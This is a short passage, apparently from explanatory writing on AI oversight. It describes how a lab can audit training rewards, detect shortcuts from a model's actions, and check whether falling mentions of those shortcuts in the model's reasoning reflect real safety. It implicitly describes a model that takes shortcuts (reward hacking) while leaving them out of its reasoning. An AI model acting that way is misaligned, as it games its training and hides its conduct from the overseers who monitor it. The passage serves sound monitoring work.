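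Another lab can therefore list every reward and penalty in its training and check which text each one is based on. It can also identify shortcuts by looking only at the model's actions, then measure what proportion of them the model mentions in its reasoning. If that proportion drops from one version of the model to the next, the lab should find out why before it takes fewer mentions of shortcuts as evidence that the model is safer.
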